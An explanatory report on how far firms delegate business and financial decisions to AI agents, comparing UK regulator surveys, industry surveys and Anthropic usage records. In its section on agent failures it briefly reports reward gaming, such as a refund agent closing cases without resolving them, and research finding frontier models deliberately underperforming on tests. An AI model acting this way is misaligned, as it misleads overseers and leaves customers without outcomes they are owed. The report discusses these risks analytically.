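# AI systems making business and economic decisions: the pace of delegation and its risks

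## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

A business delegates to AI when it lets an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person in the firm used to make. Companies already do this with refunds, prices, stock orders, loan applications and changes to live software, and a few let AI systems move money. Shops have used automatic reorder rules, and lenders have scored applicants by computer, for decades. Newer software can take an instruction in plain English, work out a series of steps and carry them out in the firm's own systems. Researchers and regulators disagree about how much firms have delegated, how well the software decides, and whether the economy becomes more fragile when thousands of firms delegate at once, partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

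Software that drafts invoices automates a task. It fills in hours and rates from a database, and a clerk can correct a wrong rate before the invoice goes out. Paying a supplier's invoice may take the same click on screen, but it requires judging whether the goods arrived, whether the bill is a duplicate, and whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. Once the money is sent, recovering it may take months. A firm that lets an AI system make these judgments and send the payment has handed over a decision.

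*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), makes much the same distinction. It argues that delegating is more than dividing up work, because it also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The paper pays particular attention to reversibility, meaning how far anyone can undo the effects of an action. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one, making a trade or deleting a database isn't, so the paper recommends tighter limits on authority for those actions.

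In the UK, though, a firm that hands a decision to an AI agent remains legally responsible for it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, and its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a firm as responsible for an agent's conduct as for an employee's, even when another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In October 2026 the CMA and three other regulators added that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation deploying it, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal round-up.

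### Rules, predictions and agents

Three kinds of system make decisions for firms: fixed rules, predictive models, and agents built on language models. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) describes these as generations of financial automation and argues that they differ mainly in how much of the decision process they automate, and less in how sophisticated the model is.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person writes in advance, such as "when stock of this item falls below 20, order 100 more." The computer follows it exactly every time, even in cases its author never considered. If the item goes out of fashion, for example, the computer still orders 100 more whenever stock falls below 20. Such mistakes are stupid, but they are easy to trace because anyone can read the rule.

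A predictive model finds patterns in past records and uses them to estimate a number, such as the chance that a borrower will miss payments or next week's demand for umbrellas. This was the usual form of AI in British finance in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees) accounted for 32% of reported AI uses, while transformers, the design behind language models, accounted for 10%. Generative AI has since become the more common form. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the survey's latest edition, gives its share as 56% of reported systems, although the two editions drew on different sets of firms.

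A prediction becomes a decision when somebody attaches a threshold to it, for example by refusing every applicant whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. Both the estimate and the threshold can be wrong. Estimates become less accurate when today's customers stop resembling the ones in the records, for instance once a recession begins, and this is hard to notice because the output still looks precise. Unfairness in old records can also make new scores unfair.

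An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools (sending, buying, changing records). *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, the forum where four UK regulators coordinate their digital work, contrasts ordinary generative AI, which responds to queries and creates outputs, with agentic systems, which assess a goal, plan the work and execute it. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes how models created content on request at the start of the decade, how companies trained models to reason through requests from late 2024, and how systems now chain together sequences of actions.

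Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can fail in ways that a rule or a score cannot. It may misread a document or produce a plausible but false fact (a "hallucination"), then act on it and carry the error into later steps. Tomašev and colleagues describe two further problems. First, if the designers set an imperfect target, the system may meet it without doing the job. For example, a refund agent scored on closed cases might close them without resolving them. Second, current models comply with almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass unchecked down a chain of agents. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite laboratory work in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests.

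In practice, firms combine these systems. A lender's agent might collect an applicant's documents and call a credit model for a score, while a fixed cap limits the size of the loan. When the result is wrong, the firm first has to find out which part caused the error.

### One refund at four levels of autonomy

The damage an agent's mistake does depends partly on the agent's autonomy level, meaning how much it may do without a person. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and markets, use four levels in their joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026): decision support, constrained execution, conditional autonomy and broad autonomy.

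Suppose a customer buys a £120 coat online in late November and asks for a refund 40 days later. The shop normally allows returns for 30 days, but it has promised to take back anything bought before Christmas until the end of January. The customer should get the refund, but the shop's AI agent overlooks the promise and applies the 30-day limit. The CMA gives a similar example of a refund agent going wrong, in which the agent does not always take the firm's extended returns policy into account.

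Under decision support, the agent finds the order and drafts a refusal, and an employee decides whether to send it. If the employee remembers the Christmas promise, they can correct the mistake. If they have 200 more cases in the queue and click "send" without checking, the customer gets the wrong answer. Formally, the firm has delegated nothing at this level, but whether that is true in practice depends on how carefully the employee reviews the draft.

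With constrained execution, the agent acts alone but only within rules the firm has set beforehand, so it works quickly but has very little discretion. The shop might let it pay any refund under £150 on unworn goods inside the 30-day window, to the original payment card, and send everything else to staff. The coat is outside the window, so an employee handles the request. The customer waits longer but may well get the right answer.

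Under conditional autonomy, the agent decides case by case whether to refund, offer an exchange or waive a deadline, and only certain actions need human sign-off (a person's approval before the decision takes effect). The Bank's 2024 survey had a similar category, "semi-autonomous", for systems designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous decisions. But somebody has to specify in the system's settings which decisions are critical. A shop that worries about fraud will require sign-off on large outgoing payments, which guards against its own losses but not the customer's. If the agent refuses to refund the coat, no money goes out, so the refusal goes straight to the customer and nobody at the shop sees it.

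The order of the levels is a little odd, because an agent with conditional autonomy has more room for judgement than one with constrained execution but may also need more human approvals. An agent with constrained execution may need none.

At broad autonomy, the agent starts tasks as well as finishing them, with limited human involvement while it works. It might detect that a courier has lost a batch of parcels and refund the buyers before they write in, or tighten the returns rules for people who send a lot back. Staff look at weekly totals, so the agent could wrongly refuse every late Christmas return until somebody reads the complaints. If 5,000 customers have each sent back a £120 coat, the shop has kept £600,000 it owes them. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, and wants firms to correct faults quickly where an agent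 deals with large numbers of people. Broad autonomy is rare so far, with 2% of firms reporting it, according to DIGIT.

The level applies to a particular agent doing a particular task, so one firm can have agents at all four levels. A single agent might be able to issue a £20 credit note on its own but have to ask about a £500 one.

### What firms gain and what they give up

The most obvious reason to delegate is cost. The Legal 500 reports that firms in the 2026 survey rated efficiency, automation and productivity as the largest current benefits of AI. Speed matters too, especially for fraud checks and pricing, and an agent can answer customers at any hour. A fixed rule is also more consistent than two clerks, who may decide the same case differently. This advantage is weaker for agents, since a language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same complaint.

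Delegating a decision also brings the cost of checking the work. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the economists' idea of transaction costs, the overheads of negotiating with and monitoring whoever does the work. Routine jobs that are easy to monitor are cheap to delegate, but rigorous monitoring of high-consequence jobs can cost so much that using a human is cheaper. They also raise the old management question of span of control, which is how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring and letting errors through. The fewer decisions a firm checks, the more it saves, but the later it learns about its mistakes.

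The firm also loses some of what its staff knew. The employee who packed the parcels in December knows about the Christmas promise even if nobody wrote it into the agent's instructions. The firm may not fully understand the replacement, either. In the Bank's 2024 survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology, largely because they had bought models from outside. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group that officials of the Bank and the FCA co-chair, record members' concern that vendors change their systems at short notice and leave firms little control over the result.

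Economists would recognise this as a principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the work has different aims from the party who asked for it. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation" but stressed that neither delegation nor this kind of misalignment is new. Firms have long used audits and spending limits to cope with careless or self-interested staff. They can use both with AI agents too, though the threat of dismissal probably won't work on them.

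### Operational and financial decisions

Operational decisions keep a business running, such as how much stock to hold, what to charge, how many people to put on a shift and whether to release a software change. Financial decisions commit money or credit, such as granting a loan, making a payment or placing a trade. Firms treat the two differently. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) describes financial companies as willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and customer communications, but reluctant to let them approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

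That reluctance concerns agents; predictive models are more established in financial decisions. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. The FCA expects agents to follow, and it commissioned a review of retail finance on the premise that AI systems will come to initiate transactions and execute decisions within agreed parameters.

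Financial decisions are hard to separate from other business decisions. A refund is both customer service and a payment. Changing the prices of 40,000 products is effectively a financial decision, and a bad software release can stop a bank's payments altogether.

### Materiality, and when one firm's failure becomes everyone's

Materiality is a better guide to the stakes. It is how much harm a wrong decision by the system could do to the firm, its customers or the market. In its 2024 survey the Bank asked firms to rate the materiality of each of their AI uses based on size, such as the sums at risk or the number of customers a model applies to, and purpose, including how heavily business decisions rest on the model and how it could affect the firm's solvency. Firms rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. High-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, risk and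 compliance, and retail banking.

The materiality rating applies to the whole system, so small individual decisions can still add up to a large exposure. For example, 5,000 coats at £120 each come to £600,000. Materiality also does not rise and fall with autonomy. An agent with complete freedom to order printer paper can do little harm, while a decision-support tool that makes recommendations on £200 million loans can do a great deal if the credit committee usually follows them.

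Firms assign these ratings themselves, based on what they can see. Fifty lenders might each correctly give the same third-party document checker a low rating for their own business, even though it could matter a great deal to lending as a whole.

Systemic fragility is the likelihood that a local failure spreads or repeats across many firms and disrupts a whole market or economy. If one shop refuses its Christmas returns, customers complain, the CMA may fine it, and rivals pick up some trade, but the trouble mostly stays with that shop. If half the clothing shops in the country rent the same refund agent, and the supplier's January update loses track of extended returns policies, they all refuse at once, even though they have never dealt with one another. That would still be more a consumer scandal than an economic crisis, but a similar failure in credit is more worrying. Lenders that turn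 away the same kind of small business in the same week can push sound borrowers into default, even though each lender's tightening looks sensible in its own files.

Sharing a supplier is the obvious way for AI failures to become correlated across firms, but perhaps not the only one. Members of the AI Consortium noted that speed, autonomy and common dependencies can produce correlated failures even when firms use different underlying models. The Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has picked out four areas to monitor: the core financial decisions of banks and insurers, financial markets, the companies that supply AI services, and cyber threats (Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

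In a speech published by the BIS, the central banks' own bank, Breeden broadens the question for financial stability from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. Gong goes further and argues that the effect on markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. That claim is theoretical. Gong's paper includes one exploratory study of how share prices moved when companies announced new agent capabilities, but Gong does not present it as a validation of the full model.

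## Surveys of how much authority firms give to AI

In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. In other surveys from the same year, over half of companies reported letting AI act without routine approval. Both figures can be roughly right, because the surveys used different questions and covered different firms.

### What British financial firms reported

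The two regulators received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, and 86% of these firms used AI. The detailed questions about agents were in a longer version of the survey, which 105 firms completed. DIGIT gives their answers by level: 80% used agents for decision support, 46% for constrained execution, 22% with conditional autonomy and 2% with broad autonomy. The figures add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels. The share of firms with any agents was also 80%, so nearly every firm with agents has some that only advise.

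Of the 105 firms, 2% is two firms, and one more yes would have made it 3%. The 46% figure is more reliable because it represents about 48 firms, all in the same position as the shop with the £150 refund limit.

Most of the agents work on internal productivity and coding. Sixteen percent of firms used agents to send automatic messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. At most 9% used agents for any one of placing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that don't let AI decide trades. They presumably have reasons other than a lack of engineers.

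The Legal 500 cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part. Firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI probably use more of it than firms that give up halfway, which would make both the 80% and the 2% too high for British finance in general. However, firms reported on themselves, and an agent may have more freedom than the person filling in the form realises.

Counting firms also gives a small building society the same weight as a global bank. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that almost half of the firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most had 43% of all systems. Lewis Silkin adds that the top ten had 62% of the high-materiality systems. The percentages therefore greatly understate how much those ten firms' use of agents matters.

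Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, but the number of such systems rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that firms have become more cautious. Some of the growth in the total may come from a different mix of firms answering.

### The 2% of 2024 and the 2% of 2026

The Bank of England also published a figure of 2% in 2024, but it measured something different. Of all the AI uses that 118 firms reported, 2% made decisions with full autonomy. The 2026 figure is the share of firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent, so the matching figures don't mean that nothing changed in two years.

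If AI decides entirely alone in 2% of use cases, almost any share of firms could have handed over some decision completely. Suppose 100 firms have 50 use cases each, and AI decides alone in 100 of the 5,000. The share of firms would be 100% if each firm had one of those cases, but only 2% if two firms had 50 each.

The two editions also covered different kinds of system. The 2024 question covered all AI, including predictive models, so a model that blocked suspicious card payments without human review could count as fully autonomous. The four levels used in 2026 apply to agents, and that model would probably not be counted. In 2024, 55% of use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making. The 2026 figures for agents can't update that number, so the two editions don't show whether autonomy in British finance rose, fell or stayed the same.

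### Controls before and after launch

Of the 2026 respondents, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance group or a forum on model risk. Lewis Silkin notes that most firms also had people approve AI systems, reviewed systems before launch and checked their vendors. Only around half reported each of the later controls, such as ongoing monitoring, periodic review and leakage testing (checking whether a system reveals confidential data).

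This is backwards for agents. A predictive model stays the same until somebody retrains it, though the world around it may change. An agent built on a rented language model can change overnight when the supplier updates the model, a complaint that members of the AI Consortium made about their vendors. A firm that tested its refund agent in March and never checked it again would not know if it began misreading receipts in June. Human approval may not catch such errors, since it depends on how well people check what they approve, which researchers have studied separately.

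### Suppliers and exit plans

Firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from third parties. Third-party systems made up 17% of all reported AI systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among high-materiality systems, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

Firms understand third-party AI much less well than their own. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they built in-house, while 24% had deep knowledge of third-party AI. For high-materiality third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Banks have long used model risk management to test and document their models, but 54% of respondents had difficulty applying it to vendors' models. This is unsurprising because model risk management assumes that somebody can inspect how the model works.

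Many firms also depend on the same few suppliers, which economists and regulators call provider concentration. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, up from 73% in 2024. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54%, up from 44% in 2024 and 18% in 2022. These shares give every relationship equal weight, so the supplier of a stationery-ordering agent counts as much as the supplier of a credit model. In 2024 the regulators also asked each firm for only its top three suppliers in each category, which would leave many small suppliers out of the count.

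A global survey by Cambridge Judge Business School found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These add up to 168%, so many firms must use more than one supplier. A second supplier could be a backup for the first, or it could do a different job, in which case the failure of either would hurt the firm.

An exit plan sets out how a firm would move to another supplier or manage without one. Firms in the British survey described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans, according to Lewis Silkin. Untested plans can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm would have to test every agent again during an emergency.

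Forty percent of the firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. The Treasury has designated four cloud computing suppliers as critical to the financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. This allows the Bank and the FCA to oversee the suppliers' resilience, which they were due to start doing in July 2026. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models many firms use.

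### Surveys with much higher figures

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports very different results. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, worked with the forecasting company Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 senior business and government leaders in 25 countries in July and August 2026. Of these leaders, 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% said they let agents initiate financial transactions, and 19% said they let agents sign and execute contracts.

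All of these leaders worked at organisations that already use agents and have a revenue or budget of at least $250 million, so the 41% excludes firms without agents. "Make or approve" could also include decisions that a person signs off afterwards, and "material" may mean different things to a hospital group and a shipping line.

EY reported that 99% of the organisations it surveyed had an agent issue or near miss in the past year. A near miss is a wrong action that was stopped before it did harm. EY did not measure severity, so an agent that tried to send a report to the wrong folder could count alongside one that paid a fraudster. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of the few with monitoring, detection and recovery across most of their agents stopped every such action in time, compared with 62% of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation.

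The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers for the consultancy Avanade, at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* gives the results by type of AI. 59% of respondents said that their conversational AI and virtual agents either follow preset rules without routine checks or complete entire processes without anyone's approval. The figure was 56% for predictive models, for language processing and for robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps), and 54% for tools that write text or code. The five numbers are suspiciously close together for such different technologies. Robotic process automation is meant to run without review, so one would expect its figure to be far higher than a chatbot's. Perhaps many managers answered from a general impression of how their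 company treats AI. 37% of respondents also said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

The highest figure comes from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. In it, 70% said that AI in their organisation now makes decisions and takes actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change the live software that customers use with nobody checking. The article's advice comes from a vice-president of Illumio, which sells software that limits what intruders, and now agents, can reach on a network.

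VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers about the same kind of change. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents with autonomous agents said they let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% did. Companies don't rebuild their release systems in four weeks, so most of the drop must come from changed plans or different respondents. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group. The August group had more people who make the final decision on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share among final decision-makers alone fell from 88% to 61%.

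Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, surveyed 20 large financial groups with 78 local affiliates in July and August. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that 30% used agentic AI (six groups, if the base is the 20 groups) and 25% were piloting it. 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026) gives the regulator's definition of agentic AI, which covers AI that can decide on and carry out steps towards a goal by itself, including fetching data. The 30% would therefore include firms with any such agents, even ones that only search documents. The main uses were searching for information, drafting, software development and office workflows, with some trading-related work.

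Survey estimates of the share of financial firms that have AI agents range from 13% to 80%. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a research institute surveyed firms in Hong Kong between January and July and found that 13% had implemented agentic AI and 56% planned to. In the global Cambridge survey, about 21% had moved beyond pilots, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The British figure of 80% probably includes many firms whose agents are coding assistants and office tools.

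### Why the answers run from 2% to over half

The surveys are easier to compare with the wording next to the number.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, via DIGIT | 105 UK financial firms | Agents start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% |
| Same survey | Same firms | Agents act within preset rules | 46% |
| EY | 1,754 leaders at organisations with agents | Agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
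| Avanade, via Help Net Security | 3,600 managers at large companies | AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes unapproved | 54–59% |
| VentureBeat, via Plumb | Readers whose organisations have autonomous agents | Some changes go live unreviewed, or will within a year | 56% |
| Security survey, via Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI does something that needed approval a year ago | 70% |

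VentureBeat's August survey of 140 people gives different figures depending on how the responses are counted. The headline figure is 56%, but 24 points of that are organisations still building the capability, so only 32% already allow agents to make unreviewed changes. These percentages exclude organisations with no autonomous agents. Including them lowers the 32% to 27%, or about 38 people. These 38 allow this only for certain low-risk agents or changes, so fewer would have said yes to a question about letting agents change anything.

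Avanade's 54–59% is not directly comparable with the Bank's 2%, because Avanade put "acts within defined rules" and "finishes whole processes with no approval" into one answer. In the Bank's terms, that answer combines constrained execution with broad autonomy. Between 46% and 48% of the British firms would fit one or the other, depending on whether the two broad-autonomy firms also have agents at the lower level. Avanade's respondents all worked at large companies and came from seven sectors, only one of which was finance, which could easily account for the remaining gap of about ten points.

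Some gaps between the surveys remain after allowing for differences in wording. In EY's survey, 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, while at most 9% of the British financial firms let agents initiate payments or expected to. EY surveyed only organisations that use agents, but even among the British firms that have agents, the share is at most about 11%, and EY's figure is still nearly double. Regulation probably explains part of the difference, since financial firms answer to a regulator for payments that go astray, unlike a manufacturer that lets an agent pay for spare parts. EY's "financial transactions" may also cover more than payments.

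A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, conflicts more severely with the Bank's. Banking Dive reports that in June 2026 it found 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, which is not far above the Bank's 46% if autonomy includes acting within preset rules. If it means acting freely, one of the two surveys is badly wrong.

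Answers also depend on the respondent's job. A chief executive may know the company's strategy without knowing how its AI systems are configured, and an engineer may know the configuration without knowing the strategy. Questions about confidence also tend to produce higher figures than questions about what a system has recently done. In the security survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a third of organisations in EY's survey would trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, but only 21% have agents that initiate any.

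Many of the organisations that publish these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. EY and Avanade advise companies on AI, so they benefit from findings that agents are widespread and controls are weak. EY's main finding is that organisations with better controls save more. Firms answering a regulator have the opposite incentive. A bank that lets an agent act with little oversight may not want to tell the FCA, even in a survey whose results are anonymous. The sponsors' surveys therefore probably overstate how much authority firms give to AI, and the regulators' surveys probably understate it, although nobody has measured by how much.

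### How many firms use AI at all

Nearly all of these respondents work at large companies, financial firms or firms that already have agents. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a much better sample for the economy as a whole. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the data released on 22 October 2026, averaged over six surveys. Of businesses with 250 or more employees, 40.7% had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. The share was 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

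Most businesses are small, so the overall rate is lower. A Census working paper put it at 18% of firms in late 2025 and early 2026, according to *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article in The Culled Criterion, a news site with AI-assisted staff. Weighted by number of employees, the rate was 32%.

Other surveys of ordinary businesses found far higher AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. The executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American small-business owners who had been through its own training programme, and 86% used AI. Only 15% had fully integrated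 it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), and 18% used agentic AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). Owners who signed up for a business course are likely to be keener on AI than the average small-business owner.

The Census question covers AI use rather than authority, but it limits how widely the EY figure can be applied. If 41% of all AI-using companies let agents make or approve material decisions, the share among US businesses with at least 250 staff would be 41% of 40.7%, or about 17%. Using the 69% from Yotzov and colleagues instead gives about 28%. Both estimates are probably too high, since many companies that use AI have no agents. This rough arithmetic combines data from different countries and months, but it suggests that "four in ten companies" describes EY's sample and is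 a poor guide to the economy.

### How fast firms are handing over authority

Firms are clearly using more AI. In the Census data, between 3% and 5% of businesses in each size group used it to produce goods or services in late 2023, and between 7% and 13% did by September 2025. The Bureau then widened its question to cover any business function, so the later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The new series starts higher and rises steadily for every size group from February to October 2026. The British figures rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

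Changes in authority are much harder to track because none of these surveys repeats the same question about authority with the same firms. The Bank and the FCA changed what they counted, VentureBeat surveyed different readers each month, and EY ran its survey for the first time in 2026. If the British regulators keep their four levels in the next edition, comparing the two editions will show which levels are growing.

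The closest thing to a measure of change is that 70% of security respondents said they let AI do things that needed approval a year earlier. Their answers depend on memory, and one trivial task is enough for a yes. Still, it seems unlikely that so many would say yes if firms were not giving AI more authority. AI companies can collect records of what agents do at work from their own systems. These records don't depend on memory, but they cover only each company's own customers.

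In Britain, 14% of the firms in the full survey planned to introduce agents within a year, which would raise the share using them from 80% to 94%. The share using agents for automated customer messages would roughly double. In Hong Kong, 95% of the firms the regulator surveyed expected to speed up their use of AI. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026) reports that the regulator wants controls in proportion to an application's authority and potential impact, without requiring human approval of each output or action. Firms can abandon their plans, as the VentureBeat figures may show. In July, 20% of its respondents with agents expected to keep human review of production changes for the foreseeable future, and in August 42% did.

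The surveys suggest that many large firms already let AI act inside preset limits and that this will spread within a year or so, mostly in coding, office work and customer messages. Letting agents move money or trade is still uncommon in finance, and few British financial firms plan to start before late 2027. That could change with little effect on the percentages, because ten firms hold 62% of the high-materiality systems in the British survey. If three of them gave their agents broad autonomy, the share of firms doing so would rise from 2% to about 5%.

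## Records of how AI agents are used at work

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the company's own records in place of managers' answers. One set of records, like the other from late 2025 and early 2026, covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as looking up an order or sending an email. Customers' agents made these calls through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build Claude into their software. Anthropic can't join these calls into sessions, so it may see an email go out without seeing the rest of the job.

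### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

Anthropic timed each "turn", which starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

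The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company infers that better models can't fully explain it and that people were also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. It thinks models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Its own employees' sessions are consistent with this. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

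This is decent evidence about a small group of ambitious users but weak evidence about everyone else. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people went back to work after the holidays. Run time is also a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

The time an agent spends on a task is an even rougher measure of how much a decision matters. A coding agent could spend 45 minutes tidying test files that no customer will use, while a refund agent could take five seconds to wrongly refuse a refund on a £120 coat.

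### Why experienced users interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead have every action approved automatically, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, so that may not mean people stop paying attention as they get used to the agent.

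Both rates can rise together because reviewing an action beforehand and interrupting the agent are two ways to catch the same mistake. Suppose the agent is about to delete the wrong folder. A new user sees the request and refuses it, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approvals has to notice the mistake and interrupt the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work, and it argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

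That is probably part of the explanation, though Anthropic also earns more when customers let its agents do more. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. About 91% of experienced users' turns ran without interruption, which could mean that the work was going well or that the users weren't watching.

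Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but the refund agent that overlooked the Christmas returns promise would have had no reason to ask.

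Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so it is fairly safe to let an agent carry on and then check the result. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so trust could grow more slowly there. Claude Code's users also spend far more time with AI than the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed. They average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

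### What customers' agents do

The API records cover a wider range of work, but software engineering still accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

Anthropic estimated that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The share with a person involved was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's staff checked them by hand and found that it sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

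Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is a share of calls rather than jobs, and most of the calls in any job are for reading and checking. A refund agent might look up the order, read the returns policy and check the payment history before it sends any money. If the average job took 25 calls, 0.8% would mean one irreversible action for every five jobs. Long jobs, such as software work with hundreds of small edits, also contribute more calls to the sample, which could make the share look smaller than it is in customer service.

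Claude also scored groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Installing bug fixes on live websites scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, which is surprisingly low for an activity that can lose all the money involved. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

### Handing over a whole task

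Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 sorts conversations by how much the user leaves to Claude. It counts two patterns as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for something and then asks for changes, for example to make an email more casual. The other patterns, such as working through a draft together or asking Claude to check something, count as augmentation.

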